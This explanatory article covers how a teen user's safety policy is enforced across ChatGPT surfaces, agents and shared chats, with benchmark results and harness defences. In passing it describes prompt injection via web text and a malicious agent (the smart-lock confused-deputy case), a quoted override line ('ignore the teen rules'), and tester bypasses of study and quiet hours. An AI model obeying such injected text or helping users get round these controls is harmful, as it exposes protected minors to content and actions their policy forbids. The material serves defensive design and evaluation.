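# Keeping one user's safety rules in force across AI agents, tools and group chats

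## How a safety rule is tied to one user, and where it can be lost

Most safety rules in an AI product, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent, apply to every user. Others depend on who the user is. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT treats violent roleplay more cautiously for a 13-year-old, under a setting that an adult can turn off but the 13-year-old cannot. The limits and duties that apply because of who a user is make up a *user-specific policy*, and a person whose account carries extra safety rules is a *protected user*. Minors are the main example, but adults can have such policies too. An adult can switch on the same caution, and OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious suicide concern.

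Keeping such a rule in force was fairly simple while the assistant was one text box. Assistants now also talk, browse websites, run code, make images and sometimes answer groups. Each place where the user meets the model is a *surface*. A user's rule has to reach every surface, and any other program that does part of the work in the background. *Policy inheritance* means passing a user's policy to every tool, agent or conversation that acts for or speaks to that user. Designers can try to keep the rule in the model by training it to act on what it has learned about the user. They can also keep the rule in the software around the model, or close off the surfaces where it is hard to enforce.

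### What ChatGPT for Teens is made of

The running example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI automatically places an account in it when the holder states an age between 13 and 17, or when its system estimates that the holder is under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

ChatGPT for Teens uses the same model as ChatGPT, though its name suggests a separate product. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT." The Youth AI Safety Institute is the testing arm of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. Its audit, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, breaks the product down into settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. OpenAI turns these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

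Each of these parts can be lost in a different way. A setting is a value stored with the account, such as "voice off", and it has no effect unless a program reads it before acting. A prompt is text that the company's software sends to the model along with the user's message, so it has no effect on a copy of the model that never receives it. A classifier is a program that sorts messages or images into categories such as "possible self-harm", and it can sort only those sent to it. Interface features (pop-ups, buttons and reminders) exist only in the app that displays them.

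All of this belongs to the *harness*, the ordinary software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and can block its actions. The model matters too. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and in December 2025 it added a set of Under-18 Principles. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes these principles as its "intended model behavior". Training or a prompt still has to put them into effect.

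Study Hours shows why the choice of part matters in practice. A parent picks times of day when new chats start in study mode, which gives hints and guiding questions instead of answers. The app turns this mode on by putting "@study" at the front of each message. The Institute's testers deleted those characters once per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI had promised only a starting mode, so this is hardly a failure of the feature, but a parent could easily think study mode was enforced. Quiet Hours is harder to get around because the whole app shuts down for the scheduled period. The testers bypassed it only by changing the device's time zone.

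### Limits and duties

A *limit* restricts what the protected user may see or do. On teen accounts, the content limits cover graphic violence and gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The updated principles add limits on the relationship itself. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a chart comparing adult and teen rules, also includes a commercial limit of no ads for teens on any tier.

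A *duty* requires an action. ChatGPT is supposed to urge a teenager in imminent danger to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and to encourage seeking help from trusted people offline. OpenAI has also committed to alerting a linked parent in some situations, suggesting breaks, reminding teenagers that they are talking to an AI, and warning them before they upload a private image.

The distinction between limits and duties matters because a program could obey every limit by doing nothing, and would then fail every duty. A filter on outgoing text can stop a forbidden sentence, but it won't detect that a helpline number is missing unless somebody has also built a way to detect the situations that call for one. A single reply can obey a limit and still fail a duty. In one of the Institute's test exchanges, ChatGPT correctly refused to help a teenager get pills for finals week, but it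 gave no helpline and did not suggest talking to an adult or a doctor.

The parental alert is the most demanding of the duties because several steps have to work in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which describes the system at launch, software flags signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. In Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, gave a target of one hour from the prompt to the alert. The alert can arrive only if the flagging software covers the surface where the teenager is writing and a parent has already linked an account. A false alarm does more harm than a needless refusal because it reveals something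 to a parent about the teenager's private conversations, even though the alert does not include the conversation itself. OpenAI said it expected some false alarms and preferred them to silence.

### What a parent can set

Every switch on the parent's panel requires a link between the two accounts. Either side can send the invitation and the other has to accept it. The panel looked like this in early September 2026, when Engadget went through it:

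| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra caution with graphic or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Use of the teen's conversations to train future models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Personal replies that draw on past conversations | On in some regions, off in others |
| Codex network access | Online connections by code that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's productivity agent, runs | On |
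| Cloud browser | Visits by ChatGPT Work to public websites | On |
| Voice Mode | Spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Making and editing images | On |
| Study mode | Starts new chats in study mode | Off |
| Study hours | Does the same on a schedule | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT on a schedule | Off |

OpenAI has since added a switch for Health, a feature that connects supported health data, and it too is on by default where available.

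For sensitive content, "on" means that a protection is running, but for the other six settings that start on, it means that a feature is available or that OpenAI may use the data. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the content safeguard and the alerts, but also browser access, an agent whose code can reach the internet, voice and image generation, and no schedule. The two web switches also block less than they appear to. Turning off Codex network access stops code from connecting to online services but does not affect search, plugins, apps or the cloud browser. Engadget's writer advised parents that they could probably ignore both switches for now because few teenagers would use ChatGPT Work.

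Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen experience. Their content safeguard is on and they cannot turn it off, but they have to set any study or quiet hours themselves, and no parent receives an alert in a crisis. A linked teenager or their parent can unlink at any time. If the teenager unlinks, OpenAI notifies the parent, and the safety alerts then stop. A parent may be able to turn off the content safeguard, but the other teen protections stay in place.

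OpenAI extended the protections to one product or feature at a time. It introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025 and added settings for the video app Sora a day later. It launched its Atlas browser in October, according to Torres (2026), *OpenAI Kills ChatGPT Atlas Browser After Less Than a Year*, and began piloting group chats on 13 November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). By mid-December it had extended teen protections to Sora, Atlas and group chats, and was starting to roll out age prediction, software that estimates whether an account holder is a minor. ChatGPT for Teens arrived eight months later. By then, Sora had been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Atlas had been scheduled to close on 9 August and its browsing functions to move into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to Stan (2026),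 *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*.

### A concert trip, and five ways to lose the rule

Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT to help plan a trip to a concert. She first discusses trains and a budget in an ordinary text chat. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) then looks up venues on the web. Next, she makes a poster for the trip with the image generator. Finally, she joins a group chat with two adult cousins and a friend, where an assistant answers all four. This last step can no longer happen in ChatGPT because OpenAI stopped the creation of new group chats on 9 July 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*), but it could still happen in any messaging service that puts an assistant into a shared conversation.

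A *principal* is a party whose instructions the model is meant to act on. At the start, the principals are OpenAI, the girl, and her parent if the accounts are linked. The cousins and the friend become principals when they join the chat. The owner of a venue's website never becomes one, even though the agent reads the site's text. Two errors are possible at every step. A *leak* occurs when the protected user receives or triggers something her policy forbids, and an *over-restriction* occurs when someone is refused something their own policy allows.

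The whole policy is lost if the system does not know who she is, for example because she entered an adult's birth date when she signed up. An *age signal* is any evidence about age that a system can act on, whether the user declares it, software predicts it, a document verifies it or a device sends it. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and said outright that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT correctly gave their age as 13 in its replies, but the accounts stayed adult accounts. A week may be too short for a predictor that draws on patterns of use, but the result shows that the harness can keep applying the adult rules even when the user's age is in the text the model receives.

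Even with the right account type, the rule can be lost when an agent hands off work. The agent might ask a *subagent*, a second model instance that takes on part of the task, to list venues in the city with tickets under £40 on a certain Saturday. That request doesn't mention that the ticket is for a 14-year-old, so the subagent has no reason to leave out a nightclub with a minimum age of 18. If a rule survives each hand-off 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it survives three hand-offs about 86 per cent of the time. Some protections are also limited to certain products by design. OpenAI sends alerts about disordered eating only for conversations in Chat, so a girl who mentions skipping meals to fit into a concert outfit could not trigger one in ChatGPT Work or Codex.

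The policy may reach the poster unchanged and still not fit the medium. A limit on promoting extreme beauty standards is reasonably clear when the request is for a crash diet, but it is much less clear what the limit forbids in a drawing of two girls in stage clothes, or who decides how thin a drawn figure may be. A new surface can also bring risks that the text rules never covered. For Sora, OpenAI had to write different kinds of rules. Adults could not start direct messages with teenagers, the app did not recommend teen accounts to adults, and endless scrolling was off by default. There is little outside evidence on these surfaces, and the Institute did not test image generation, voice or group chats.

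In the group chat, several users' rules conflict. One cousin asks where to get a drink after the show, an ordinary question for an adult. If the assistant answers in the shared window, the girl reads the answer too, but if it declines, it restricts the cousin unnecessarily because of someone else's age. The assistant could apply the most protected participant's limits to everyone (a *strictest-member rule*) or give each participant the version their own policy allows (a *per-recipient rule*). Both require the system to know which policy applies to each participant, and it may not know the friend's age.

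A rule can weaken over time even on one surface with one user. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, as reported in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. When a parent changes a setting, the change may also apply only to new conversations, so the girl's planning chat from last week could continue under the old rules. Break reminders, by contrast, can fail when chats are short, because they seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teenager has spent in the app. In nearly 2,000 prompts, the Institute's testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over different chats. A teenager who uses separate chats for the trains, tickets and poster could therefore plan all evening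 without seeing a reminder.

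## The case for training the model to carry the rule

OpenAI had to extend its teen protections one product at a time because settings, prompts and pop-ups work only where somebody has connected them. But every product already runs on a model, and if that model has been trained to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult, the rule can apply wherever the model is used.

On the ambitious version of this view, a model should learn the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. Suppose the girl planning her concert trip asks an agent to order stage clothes two sizes too small and to plan her meals until they fit. No content category covers shopping for clothes, and a filter on the order would find only a size and a delivery address. A model that had learned why crash diets are worse for a growing teenager than for most adults might recognize her request as a plan for one.

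Training models on the reasons for safety rules would also make the rules easier to pass between agents. An agent could tell a subagent with the same training only that the user is 14, instead of sending a list of settings that may not fit the task. This training might also reduce over-restriction, because a model that has learned why diet advice is limited could still help with a biology essay on anorexia.

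Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a general version of this argument for its constitution, a long document about Claude's values that it uses in training. It expects that explaining its reasons thoroughly will make good values more likely to develop, but concedes that Claude's outputs might not always match the document. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs a model should make. Reasoning alone seems unlikely to settle, for instance, how frankly a model should answer a 16-year-old who asks about cannabis, so somebody has to decide that and write it down.

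### What the Under-18 Principles ask for

OpenAI's answer for users aged 13 to 17 is the set of Under-18 Principles that it added to the Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI built them on four commitments:

- A teenager's safety comes first, even at the expense of other aims.
- The model should steer teenagers towards people and sources of help they can trust outside the chat.
- It should neither talk down to teenagers nor handle them as if they were grown up.
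- It should be open with them about what they can expect.

The first commitment's wording gives it priority, but the third prevents the model from using it as a general reason to refuse. A model that lectured a 17-year-old every time they asked about sex or alcohol would be condescending.

Most of the areas where the company asks for extra care match the content limits and crisis duties already described. The list also includes drugs and other dangerous substances, and requests to help a teenager keep something unsafe secret. In all these areas the model should be stricter and offer safer alternatives.

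The item on secrets is one rule that needs judgement, because a harmless request and a harmful one could share most of their words. A girl might ask for help hiding a surprise party from her mother, or hiding that she is going to the concert with a man she met online.

The roleplay limit is blunter and, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, rules out first-person romantic or sexual roleplay even when the prompt is fictional, historical or educational. ChatGPT could presumably still explain the balcony scene in *Romeo and Juliet* to a teenager, but it should not act out the scene with them as Romeo.

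The limits on the relationship itself, which OpenAI updated in August 2026 and which also stop the model from implying that it is conscious, are a different kind of rule. A roleplay ban applies to one type of request, whereas a rule about how warmly the assistant speaks applies to every reply, including one about train times. Dependence can also build up over weeks of replies that each look harmless, which makes it an awkward target for a filter that checks one message at a time. (The next section takes up what checks outside the model can do.)

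### Where a teen rule ranks

A model often receives instructions that conflict. OpenAI handles this with a *chain of command*, which gives each instruction a level of authority and tells the model to follow the higher one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, sets out these levels:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Refusing to help make a bomb |
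| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A rule that varies with the user's age |
| Developer | A company building on OpenAI's models | "Discuss only concerts and travel" |
| User | The person typing | "Answer in French" |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Avoiding swearing, until the user asks for a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the assistant's own messages | Text on a venue's website |

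OpenAI counts the Under-18 Principles among its hard rules, the root-level and system-level instructions that neither developers nor users can override. The October text, written before the Principles, gave the user's age as a reason for having a system level. Root rules are the same for everyone, so a company that wants different rules for different people needs a level that it can vary but its customers cannot.

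If the girl types "ignore the teen rules" halfway through a chat, that is a user-level instruction and should not change the limits. A developer's instruction to play a devoted boyfriend should not change them either. A line hidden on a ticket website saying that all visitors are adults has no authority. Parents have no level of their own in this scheme, so a parent's choice can bind the model only if OpenAI's software turns it into a higher-level instruction.

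### From an account to an answer

The ranking matters only once the rule is in the model's context, and it takes several steps to get from the birth date on the girl's account to a suitable answer.

First, software has to turn the account's status into text, because a model does not look up accounts on its own. It works from its *context*, which is the instructions, messages and tool results that the harness supplies for a given reply. For a teen account, the harness can add a system message that says the user is a minor or lists the rules that apply. OpenAI notes that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has information about safeguards outside the model. It may therefore have no information about whether a parent will receive an alert.

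ChatGPT also shortens conversations that grow too long for the model to process, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. If a girl mentions her age in the third message, the model may no longer have that message by the three-hundredth. An instruction tied to her account is safer because the harness can supply it again with every reply.

Second, training has to make the model act on the text. In outline, the company produces answers to many requests with the age information present, scores the answers against the written policy, and adjusts the model towards the better ones. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, did something similar on a small scale. They had one model grade answers to children's questions, revised the answers using its comments, and trained a child-safe model called KIDLlama on the results.

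Third, the model has to apply what it learned to a request that did not appear in training. The case for this view depends on that step, but OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation where those reasons no longer apply. Training can also lag behind the Spec, because OpenAI usually writes it for the model it expects to have up to three months later. Somebody therefore has to test what a model does with a user's age.

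### Do models use what they know about the user?

Early results were poor. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a test of requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record. For example, a person with alcohol use disorder asks an agent to buy beer. The benchmark pairs 157 such profiles with 1,507 requests that the model should refuse. It also includes 429 requests from people with ordinary profiles, which the model should fulfil.

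On average, the 18 models refused 18.6 per cent of the risky requests and 18.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of requests, but it suggests that the typical model of that generation barely used the profile. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8 per cent of the risky requests and 30.5 per cent of the ordinary ones.

In and colleagues then asked the models to work out what they should avoid with this particular user before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose to 83.5 per cent on the risky requests and fell to 25.4 per cent on the ordinary ones, so it became safer and more helpful. This is encouraging for the training view, because at least one model had relevant knowledge it wasn't using. Most of the others improved much less, and a few got worse.

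Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about teenagers. It counts refusal as the only safe answer, even when a person with depression wants the ingredients for a margarita, and many people would consider that too restrictive. It also tests models that are long out of date. Its results still show a large gap between questions, where the average safety score was 43.1 per cent, and tasks in which the model acted as an agent, where it was 9.9 per cent. Many of the agent tasks were simple purchases by people with medical conditions, so the type of request may explain part of the gap.

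Newer models respond far more strongly to a stated age. Arif and colleagues wrote 500 questions typical of children aged 7 to 11 and put them to 13 models in three versions. The first gave no sign that a child was asking. The second hinted at it, for example by mentioning a school friend. The third repeated the first but added a system instruction that the model was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, suitable language, emotional support and sensible boundaries.

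Hints raised the score by 0.887 points on average, and the stated age raised it by 1.667. Every model improved at each step. This is the best evidence that one line of context can change a model's behavior across many topics. However, the children were younger than ChatGPT's teen users, and a grader looking for child-friendly language will naturally favor a model that has been cued to use it.

The improvement also depends on which instruction a company chooses, and perhaps on its wording. *MinorBench*, a hand-built set of unsuitable questions from children, showed that six models varied widely in how well they complied under different system prompts. According to its guide for product builders, KORA, an open-source child-safety benchmark, runs each model once without a system prompt and once with a child-aware one.

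In some of the remaining failures, the model seems to apply a rule without considering the reason for it. For example, telling a child to talk to a trusted adult is usually good advice, but a parent or relative might be the one causing the harm. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions where this was possible. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved.

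### Right answers for the wrong reason

The results in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) are the hardest for this view to explain. The paper tested six models on 118 requests, each with the added line "User feature: user is a teen." Of the requests, 43 were recognisably about sex, alcohol or other substances, and the other 75 only asked for films or television series to watch. A further test replaced one word in each viewing request, so that "popular TV series" became "explicit TV series". A grading model judged whether each answer suited a teenager, and the table gives the percentage that did not.

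| Model | Sex and substance requests | Film and TV requests | Film and TV requests with "explicit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 33.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-12B | 11.6 | 85.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 |

Every model had the user's age in its context, but every one did worse on requests that sounded harmless. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers about sex or substances, but it recommended adult-rated titles to teenagers in four out of five cases. Misra and colleagues drew their requests from the *LUCid* benchmark (2026), which had already shown the same pattern, so the two results are not independent.

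Adding the word "explicit" to a request for films reduced unsuitable answers in five of the six models, though the change for Claude Haiku 4.5 was small enough to be chance. Further checks on two models showed that they had mostly started refusing. Gemini 3 Flash instead usually supplied what the altered request asked for. A model that reasoned from the user's age should have chosen suitable films without the added word, so much of the training seems to have taught models to react to alarming words more than to the user's age.

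The test's grading and setup limit what the figures show. The grader failed any answer that included a single R-rated or TV-MA title, although a 17-year-old in the United States can see an R-rated film without a parent. OpenAI's teen limits concern graphic and sexual material, not film ratings, so an answer graded unsuitable does not always violate ChatGPT's policy. The strict grading mainly affects requests for something to watch and probably widens the gap. The commercial models were also the small versions in their families, and they were given one line about age instead of a full set of teen instructions.

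Some answers would be hard to defend under any standard. Gemini 3 Flash gave one teenager a list of series that "many teens enjoy" and described one of them as "definitely more adult". The model had the user's age and its description of the show was fair, but it still recommended the show.

Misra and colleagues also used activation patching to look inside two open-weight models. They copied the internal activity at the altered word from one version of a request into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed only when they patched the early layers, which tend to handle the meaning of individual words. They take this as a sign that the safety behavior depends partly on word associations. That reading is plausible, but the behavioral results are stronger evidence. Information about any word usually spreads to other positions by the middle layers, so patching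 the word's own position later would do little whether or not the reading is correct.

The worrying request on the concert trip is therefore an ordinary one. A model might handle "how do I get a fake ID?" well, then suggest a nightclub when the girl asks for somewhere fun to go after the show. Company tests could easily miss this failure. With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI began adding under-18 evaluations to its system cards (the reports it publishes with its models), in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Good scores on those evaluations would be weak evidence of how well a model handles requests that never mention a sensitive subject.

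Limits on the model's relationship with the user may be even harder to keep in force. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared how models behaved with simulated teenagers and adults. Models passed more of its tests with teenagers on average, but they claimed personal thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often. They were also 26.7 points less likely to offer steps to try independently. Claiming such feelings is close to what OpenAI's August update forbids, and offering fewer independent steps matters for a product that OpenAI sells as a study aid. The cause of these differences is uncertain because the simulated teenagers may have talked differently from the adults in ways unrelated to age.

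Knowing more about a user can weaken a rule. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants with harmless memories of a user were more willing to help with harmful requests than assistants with no memory. One assistant remembered that a user liked hiking, took a dangerous question to be about campfires, and gave detailed instructions. A teenager's account could hold her age, which calls for care, and also a year of friendly chats about chemistry club, which might make a risky question look innocent.

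Better training could plausibly fix much of this, since In and colleagues got a large improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by asking it to think about the user first. But training cannot tell a model the user's age if that information never reaches it. In tests by Arif and colleagues, the best model scored 3.31 out of 5 when it had no hint that a child was involved, while every model that received the child's age scored above 3.8.

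## The case for enforcing the rule outside the model

On the second view, a protection should be a record that ordinary software checks before any action goes ahead, however the model interprets the conversation. A model reads its instructions and everything else as one run of text. A line about the user's age can drop out when the harness shortens a long chat, and a persistent user or a sentence hidden on a web page can lead the model to ignore it. The software applies a stored value such as "purchases: off" the same way however long the chat runs and whatever the messages say.

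Security researchers have thought this way about computers in general for fifty years. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that set out design principles for secure systems. Two of those principles apply directly to a teenager's account. Under least privilege, a program gets only the rights its task needs. Under complete mediation, software checks every access, even if the program has passed earlier checks.

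The same paper sketches an assistant built on these principles. One long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, while a new agent handles each task and disappears afterwards. A filter between them releases only the facts that the task requires. But the filter might remove a fact that a user's protection depends on, such as her age, because a search for concert venues doesn't obviously require it. Sending the task agent a shorter list of permissions instead of her date of birth could avoid this problem, and fewer programs would receive her age.

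### The confused deputy

Permissions can still fail when one program asks another for help. In the *confused deputy* problem, a trusted program uses its own wider permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app with no right to read the phone's location gets it through the system settings app, which has that right. Nobody needs to break into the settings app, because it is using a permission it already has.

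They then reproduced the problem with AI agents. They installed a search agent with a malicious instruction hidden in its prompt, alongside a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, so it sent a message asking for help to unlock the front door, and the lock agent opened the door.

The 14-year-old planning her concert trip could cause the same failure without any attacker. Suppose her policy forbids purchases, but her family also uses a ticketing agent that can charge a stored card. Her assistant asks the ticketing agent for two tickets for Saturday. Software confirms that the ticketing agent may pay but doesn't check whether the girl may, so the payment goes through. Every program has followed its own rules, but the girl has bought something that her policy forbids.

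### A rule for passing permissions on

The remedy is to tie what each agent may do to the person it is working for. Let A(u) be the set of actions that user u's policy allows. Let P(parent) be what the delegating agent may do on this task, and P(child) what the agent receiving the work may do. ("Parent" here means an agent, not the girl's mother.) The inheritance rule is then:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ A(u)

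The child agent may do only what both the delegating agent's permissions and the user's policy allow, and it may be given fewer permissions than that.

For the concert trip, suppose the assistant has tools for five actions. The girl's policy rules out payment, and her mother has switched off internet access for code. The assistant hands the trip to a planner, which hands the search to a venue finder, which hands the booking to a ticket agent.

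| Action | The girl's policy, A(u) | Assistant's full tools | Hop 1: planner | Hop 2: venue finder | Hop 3: ticket agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public websites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read her calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hold tickets without paying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay with a stored card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run code that connects to the internet | No | Yes | No | No | No |

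At the first hop, the assistant's tools and the girl's policy overlap on websites, calendar and holding tickets, and the planner receives all three. The planner could pass all three to the venue finder, but it leaves out her calendar because the venue finder doesn't need it. The ticket agent needs only to hold tickets. It may well be able to charge cards when it works for an adult, but it isn't allowed to on this task.

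Checking A(u) again at later hops guards against mistakes and changes, even though the planner's permissions already lie inside A(u). Suppose a bug lets the planner pass on the right to pay. The ticket agent could inherit that right if the formula left out A(u), but the repeat check removes it at the third hop. If the girl's mother tightens a setting halfway through the task, the check also removes the permissions she has withdrawn from later hops.

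The venue finder could still pay during the second hop in that example, so software also has to check A(u) at the moment of each action. The first assistant needs that check too, because the formula limits only the agents below it. The check also guards against a rule getting lost in a hand-off, because a payment system that looks up the girl's policy itself will still block the purchase.

The identity of the person at the top of the chain, u, must not get lost. A record of what each agent may do cannot replace it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates, in which a developer declares the tools and files that an agent may use and software holds the agent to them. The girl's assistant could learn from such a certificate that the ticket agent can charge cards, but the certificate would be the same for every customer, so her policy would still have to come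 from somewhere else. Other parts of A2AS put security instructions in the model's context and rely on its reasoning to follow them.

### A separate worker for each user

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built a system, described in *Harness-MU*, that keeps a policy for each user. They designed it for an assistant shared by people with different rights, such as colleagues who may see different files. The system works in four steps.

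Before any model runs, a program called the Gatekeeper writes a permission record for each user. The record holds the user's identity, their level of authority and the protected items they may see. It comes from the organisation's declared policy, not the conversation, so a user can't change it by typing "I'm the manager".

A Mediator then turns the records into a short plan for each person, such as "grant" or "refuse but help". This step uses a model, but the model receives the authorisation as a fixed input and is told not to change it. Each plan goes to a separate Worker, a model instance that handles one user's request and doesn't see the other users' histories, so one user has no direct way to plant an instruction in another's conversation. Finally, a ComplianceChecker written in ordinary code searches each reply for text that its recipient isn't allowed to see. If it finds any, it replaces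 the reply with a fixed refusal.

A teen version could put "no purchases" in the girl's record and give her Worker a plan to match. (How to combine several people's policies in one shared chat is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

Fan and colleagues tested the system on Muses-Bench, a benchmark for assistants with several users. They ran 216 scenarios on each of four models. In most scenarios, a simulated user tried to extract protected information over several turns by faking authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. In the table, privacy is the share of unauthorised users who did not get the information, and utility is the share of authorised users who did.

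| Model | Privacy, one shared agent | Privacy, Harness-MU | Utility, one shared agent | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.589 |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the system is guaranteed to score 1.000 as long as its code runs. The test counts a leak when a reply contains a protected string, and the ComplianceChecker replaces any reply that contains one. A paraphrase of the secret would get past both, and Fan and colleagues list disguised leaks of this kind as a weakness.

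Before the final check, DeepSeek's Workers had a privacy score of 0.932 and Gemini's had 0.939, even though each Worker had a plan specifying whom to refuse. This is good evidence for checking outside the model. Separating the users also improved utility, because it reduced over-restriction as well as leaks. GPT-4.1 nano on its own turned away about three in four people who had a right to the information.

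With DeepSeek, the separation increased the number of model calls per scenario from 6 to about 51, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from 30,000 to about 152,000. It shortened the wait slightly, from 148 seconds to 131, because the Workers run at the same time.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Agents take actions as well as write replies. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to stop harmful actions such as the smart-lock attack. It applies *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy determines which actions are allowed and individual programs cannot override it.

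SEAgent labels every tool and agent. A tool's label records what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trustworthy and private. An agent's label marks it as trusted or unverified. While a task runs, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to it against a list of policies. One policy denies any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. This policy blocks the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door, so the door stays locked.

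SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases but not users, so a company would have to add a label to protect the girl. It could mark her assistant as "acting for a minor" and deny any path from that assistant to a payment. The company would also have to change what happens when a policy requires asking the user. SEAgent's options at that point include "Always allow this pattern", which a 14-year-old could use to switch off her own protection.

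SEAgent reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks of malicious instructions hidden in outside content. On one, AgentDojo, an unprotected agent had carried out 39 per cent of the attacks. On average, SEAgent reduced useful work only modestly. In one set of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked only two, both after a lookup in Wikipedia, which was labelled "unverified". In another set, correct tool use fell from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent overall, but from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent on tasks that needed two tools. The added memory system lengthened the shortest tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. The policy check took less than a hundredth of a second.

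The evidence is most limited for the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for it, so they showed that the defence worked in their smart-lock case. In their larger tests with several agents, they measured speed and task success with the policies switched off.

SEAgent allows any action that no policy covers, whereas *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) blocks such actions. *ActGov* intercepts each tool call that the model proposes and turns the call and its context into a fixed set of facts, such as which tool it uses and whether an address came from the user or from a web page. It then applies three layers of executable rules. The first allows only the tools and resources that the user's request needs, the second prohibits certain actions in every task, and the third sets conditions, such as getting approval when the target of an action is uncertain.

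A model drafts these rules, and a logic solver called Z3 tests them before deployment. For each safety property, Z3 searches all possible combinations of facts for one that the rules allow but the property forbids. Suppose the property is "no payments from a teen account" and the draft rules block card payments but omit gift vouchers. If the facts distinguish vouchers from cards, Z3 will return the voucher case and the drafting continues. Z3's proof doesn't cover the facts fed into the rules. Some of those facts come from a model that reads text, and if it gets one wrong, a correct rule can still give the wrong answer.

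In the main tests, where people also reviewed the rules, attackers succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 11 per cent when the same models had no defence. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, ActGov | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, ActGov |
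|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.650 | 0.617 |
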